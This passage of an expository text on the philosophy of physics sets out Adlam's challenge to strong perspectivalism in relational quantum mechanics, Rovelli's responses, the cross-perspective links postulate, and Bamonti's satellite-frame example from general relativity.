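- Relative to the whole group. Ana, Ben and Chloe become a group by interacting, and to describe how this happens one needs facts that hold before the group has a perspective. If strong perspectivalists treat the group as basic instead, they have no principled way to explain why these three people share a perspective and three strangers who have never met do not.
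- Relative to an outsider. If it is true only relative to Divya that the three share the information, this is no use to them, because they wanted a reason to regard their own conclusions as objective.

Adlam concludes that a community needs perspective-neutral facts about how information spreads, and she thinks Evans's example of colour already relies on them. People agree about a tomato's colour because the tomato reflects certain frequencies of light, which affect everyone's eyes in similar ways. The frequency of light depends on the reference frame, but which frequencies a tomato reflects relative to its own frame is a second-order fact. In relativity, such facts are the same for everyone.

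Strong perspectivalists might prefer an answer missing from her list, that the three share the information relative to each of them. Ana finds that Ben and Chloe agree with her, Ben finds that Ana and Chloe agree with him, and Chloe finds that Ana and Ben agree with her. This doesn't make any member special. But it is a claim about three perspectives at once, so a strong perspectivalist has to say what that claim is relative to, as with Bob's claim that his perspective misses some things. If it holds only relative to Ana, it describes Ben's and Chloe's findings as they are relative to her, and the first answer's problem returns.

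### What Bob hears Alice say

The objection is more serious when the information is the evidence for quantum theory itself. Suppose Alice measures an electron's spin in her sealed laboratory and sees "up". Bob then opens the door, asks her what she saw, and measures the electron's vertical spin himself. In Adlam's analysis, quantum theory connects the answer Bob hears with the spin he measures, but doesn't connect either one with what Alice saw.

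| What Alice saw | What Bob hears her say | What Bob finds | Does quantum theory alone rule this out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | "Up" | Up | No |
| Up | "Down" | Down | No |
| Up | "Up" | Down | Yes |

In the superposition Bob assigns to Alice and the spin, her report always matches the spin, so what she tells him will always agree with what he measures. But if results are relative to observers and quantum theory is complete, nothing in the theory specifies which result Alice saw, so the theory can't guarantee that Bob's results will match it.

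In the middle row's case, Alice would think she had said "up" while Bob heard "down". He couldn't discover this by asking her again or reading her notebook, because those are measurements too and would also give him "down". The physicist Jacques Pienaar called perspectives like these "island universes".

Many defenders of relative facts would call the middle row meaningless, because they think one can compare Alice's result with Bob's only relative to some further system. Adlam agrees that it is probably meaningless if they are right about the world. She objects to their view for this reason, because she thinks people need to be able to make such comparisons to have evidence for quantum theory.

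People have done science without ever being able to check directly whether other people's experiences match their own. Adlam replies that this did not matter in classical physics, which is about a common world that Bob could learn about from his own experiences, whatever Alice's were like. But if quantum theory is about how things are relative to many observers, Bob needs evidence about other perspectives, and he has only ever had access to his own.

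Let $Q$ be the claim that other observers' results follow quantum theory, and let $B$ be everything Bob has found. If he has no reason to expect any connection between their results and his, then

$$P(Q \mid B) = P(Q),$$

however many experiments he does. Adlam considers whether Lewis's centred worlds could help. Bob can rule out every centred world that does not fit his observations, but this tells him something about other perspectives only if he already expected perspectives to resemble each other in some way. If that expectation is correct, it looks like a neutral fact.

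Bob might say he expects it because he is not special. Adlam points out that he would be no more special if all perspectives were identical or completely random. People can't prove that the future will resemble the past either, but they can test which regularities continue and look for conditions in which they break down. They can't do this for regularities that are supposed to hold across perspectives.

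The problem may even affect Bob's own past. If Bob today counts as a different observer from Bob last week, nothing guarantees that what he now reads in his notebook matches what he saw when he wrote the entry.

Healey has argued that the situations in which the quantum theorems cause trouble are too extreme to cast doubt on experimenters' ordinary reports. Adlam thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The theorems describe cases in which observers cannot all agree, but if nothing connects their perspectives, there is no reason to expect agreement in ordinary cases either. She doesn't think decoherence is enough to connect perspectives, because it can give Alice and Bob each a stable world of tables and pointers without ensuring that it is the same world.

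Adlam presents her conclusion as a dilemma. If there is no reason to expect observers to agree, nobody has good evidence for quantum theory, and so no good grounds for any interpretation of it. If there is such a reason, she says, then whatever observers agree about is an observer-independent reality. This last step does not follow, because a neutral law that connects perspectives would give people a reason to expect agreement, but the results could still be relative. Such a law would refute strong perspectivalism without requiring results to be absolute.

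### Comparing results from inside

Rovelli (2024), in *Can Alice do science and have friends, in a relational quantum world?*, accepts that Alice never has direct access to what is the case relative to Bob, but denies that science requires such access. People learned from Copernicus that the sun does not really move upwards in the morning, but they kept the word "sunrise" for what actually happens. Rovelli thinks that "telling each other our results" likewise names whatever scientists have been doing all along, and that we have learned from quantum theory that it doesn't involve access to absolute facts.

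If Bob tells Alice that he found "up", she can expect to find "up" when she measures the same electron. This prediction is reliable even though everything in it, including the words she hears, is relative to Alice. She can also predict how often Bob will report "up" in a series of experiments, then check by asking him. Rovelli says this is all that people normally mean by predicting what someone else observes. Nobody can test whether Bob "really" saw what Alice heard him report, so Rovelli dismisses the question as meaningless, like asking whether two distant events are really simultaneous.

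He adds that the scientists who developed quantum theory are large objects in a single decoherence domain. They keep their results in books and memories that quantum effects hardly disturb, and can treat these results as common knowledge. However, they can't conclude from this that the results are absolute.

So Alice can have good evidence for quantum theory as a guide to what she will find, including what she will hear from other people. Adlam objects that Alice learns nothing from this evidence about anybody else's perspective. Rovelli answers that the regularities of nature are not relative. Whether an electron's spin is up is relative, but the probability of finding "right" in a horizontal measurement, given that the spin was up, is the same for everyone. Alice can discover a law like this, tell Bob about it, and expect it to hold for him too.

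A strong perspectivalist can't give this answer, because a law that holds for everyone is a neutral fact about physical reality. Rovelli says in this paper that only the contingent state of the world is relative, not its laws. He and Covoni later dropped this exception for laws, which rules out this answer.

It is also unclear how Alice could find out that Bob's laws are the same as hers. When he reports a regularity, the words she hears are an event relative to her. Rovelli says that if she trusts relational quantum mechanics, she will expect Bob to be like her, because the interpretation assumes that other systems can be observers too. But Adlam asked why Alice should trust the interpretation in the first place.

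*Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* defends the assumption by comparing it to the belief in other minds. Nobody has direct evidence that other people are conscious, but it would be unreasonable for anyone to conclude that they alone are. Similarly, Alice has no reason to think that things become definite only when they interact with her. Two people at a concert never have exactly the same experience, but they can share it in the ordinary sense by talking about it afterwards.

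This makes it reasonable for Alice to believe that Bob has a perspective, but it helps her less in working out what that perspective contains. People usually expect others to have experiences like their own because they have similar brains, which assumes that a given brain's state is the same for every observer. In relational quantum mechanics, the state of Bob's brain is also relative.

### Cross-perspective links

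Rovelli holds that knowledge is physical, which implies that Bob can find out what Alice knows by interacting with her. Adlam and Rovelli argued in *Information is Physical* that this did not fit the interpretation as it stood. Alice knows that she saw "up", but relative to Bob, nothing in her notebook or brain favours either result. If her knowledge is physical, something Bob can measure must correspond to what she saw.

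They therefore proposed a new postulate, called cross-perspective links. Suppose Alice measures some variable of a system, and nothing destroys the information she carries about it. Under this postulate, if Bob then measures the part of Alice that stores this information, his result will match hers. This rules out the middle row of the table. The condition about destroying information makes little difference for people, whose records are very robust, but an experimenter can easily erase a single-qubit record.

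Adlam and Rovelli's postulate replaced the older rule that comparisons between observers' accounts make sense only relative to a further system. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already suggested rules to keep these accounts consistent, but his rules held relative to an additional observer. Adlam and Rovelli thought Alice and Bob could not learn anything about each other's perspectives from such rules, so they did not make their own rule relative to another observer.

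As a result, not everything in the new version is relative. When the electron's spin turns out to be up in its interaction with Alice, that event is an absolute fact. The result is "relative to Alice" only in the sense that she alone has the information so far. Quantum states are still relative, much as "my mother" refers to different people depending on who says it.

Adlam and Rovelli explain why Bob would still get "plus" every time he tests the whole laboratory for interference, even if it is an absolute fact that Alice saw "up". They say that systems have histories but no states. What happens when two systems interact depends on their own recent interactions, direct or indirect, and Bob has not yet had one that would give him Alice's result. The interference test then destroys the information about what she saw, so nobody can recover it. Adlam and Rovelli don't offer a mechanism for this,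 and say it is simply a fact about how events depend on each other.

Adlam and Rovelli now read the postulate differently. Adlam takes it to describe an absolute relationship between Alice's perspective and Bob's, so anyone who accepts it must also accept some neutral facts. Rovelli prefers a weaker version, in which the whole statement is relative. If, relative to some system, Alice measures the spin and Bob then checks her record, their results match relative to that system. He regards this as defining what people mean by communicating, not as adding to the theory. The weaker version keeps everything relative except the laws, but Bob can no longer use it to learn about Alice's own perspective, as the original postulate was meant to allow.

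Rovelli objects that the absolute reading gives up the idea that originally led him to the interpretation, that no event happens absolutely. The reading also makes what Alice saw absolute in the way the local friendliness theorem requires, and he says that such a reality would violate common sense about space and time. He doubts that it is worth accepting these consequences for the sake of facts that are in principle inaccessible. But if the postulate is true, Alice's result is accessible to anyone who asks her before somebody erases it.

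*Relational Quantum Mechanics with Cross-Perspective Links Postulate* (2023) goes further and calls the theory "an Internally Inconsistent Scheme" in its subtitle. Given the local friendliness theorem and Riedel's version of it for relative facts, anyone who accepts the absolute links must give up another assumption, such as locality. But once they do, the theorem gives no reason to call the theory inconsistent.

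### Two clocks and two sets of satellites

Adlam objects to strong perspectivalism on the grounds that a connection between perspectives has to be part of a neutral reality. Nicola Bamonti offers a counterexample from general relativity in *Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity*. He first distinguishes two possible meanings of "neutral". A quantity is frame-independent if its value at a given event is the same in every reference frame, even though its formula depends on the frame. It is frame-free if one can construct it without a reference frame.

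In a simple model of an expanding universe, the curvature of spacetime (more exactly, a measure of it called the Ricci scalar) decreases with time as $R = 4/(3t^2)$. Suppose one clock shows the time itself, so that its reading is $\phi = t$, and another shows the cube of the time, $\phi' = t^3$. In terms of the two clocks, the curvature is

$$R = \frac{4}{3\phi^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = \frac{4}{3\,(\phi')^{2/3}}.$$

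At the event where $t = 2$, the ordinary clock reads 2 and the other clock reads 8. The formula for the ordinary clock gives a curvature of $4/(3 \times 4) = 1/3$. The formula for the other clock gives the same value, since $8^{2/3} = 4$. So the curvature is frame-independent, but neither formula is frame-free, because each uses a clock reading. A physicist can convert the ordinary clock's reading to the other clock's by cubing it.

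These clocks just put different labels on the same time. To get physically distinct frames, Bamonti uses a construction of Rovelli's that works like satellite navigation. Four red satellites start from the same point and broadcast the time elapsed on their own clocks. Anyone who receives all four signals gets four numbers, which serve as coordinates for that place and time. Four blue satellites on other paths provide a second set of coordinates. Physicists can describe the gravitational field in terms of either set, and the figures will differ. One component might be 1.732 relative to the red satellites and 2.041 relative to the blue ones.

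A map connects the two frames. For any four red numbers, it gives the four blue numbers that someone at the same place and time would receive. The map depends on how both sets of satellites move, so it is more than a change of labels. Someone who has the map and the red description of the field can calculate the blue description. The red description alone is not enough, because the blue satellites could have taken different paths without changing it.

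Bamonti sets out two ways to interpret this. The first, which he calls the View from Nowhere, is a form of moderate perspectivalism. On this view, a single situation contains the gravitational field and both sets of satellites, and the red and blue descriptions each capture part of it. Physicists can represent the whole situation without choosing a frame by grouping together all versions of the model that differ only in how they label points.

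On the View from Everywhere, the field relative to the red satellites and the field relative to the blue ones are each a complete situation, meaning that neither is part of a larger one. The red situation can be complete in this sense without including all the information about the blue satellites. The map still connects the two situations, and the frame-free representation is only a mathematical construction. If "neutral" means frame-free, this view connects perspectives without a neutral reality behind them, so Adlam's claim is false.

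### Whether the map is itself a neutral fact

The map is frame-independent. If there were also yellow satellites, translating from red to yellow and then to blue would give the same numbers as translating directly from red to blue. The map is not frame-free, however, because nobody can construct it without the two frames it connects. Bamonti accepts that if "neutral" means frame-independent, the map is neutral and his example no longer supports strong perspectivalism. He also notes that it doesn't help to deny that the map is an additional thing in the world, because it would still be a fact that the connection exists.

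A fact can mention a frame and still be neutral in Adlam's sense, as second-order facts in special relativity are. Similarly, the fact that certain red numbers correspond to certain blue numbers is about both sets of satellites, but it holds whichever set a physicist uses. So Bamonti's example shows that a connection doesn't need a common, frame-free situation behind it, though it doesn't show that strong perspectivalists can have the connection without any neutral facts.

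They could reply that the map also holds only relative to a further frame. General relativity gives no reason to think so, and the reasons for taking this further step in quantum theory do not apply to Bamonti's satellites. He leaves open whether such maps could help explain the cross-perspective links in relational quantum mechanics. His argument covers only physical relations between frames, not how people come to share knowledge, so it does not answer Adlam's question about communities.

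Bamonti does not choose between the two Views. Physicists measure the field only relative to some frame, and the red description and the map together contain all the information in the frame-free representation. A critic could therefore compare belief in a frame-free situation to Newton's belief in absolute space, which nobody could observe directly. But Bamonti allows that there may be explanatory reasons to believe in a frame-free situation. If the red and blue descriptions are of one situation, that would explain why a single map takes every part of one description into the corresponding part of the other. On the View from Everywhere, two complete situations just happen to be related this way.
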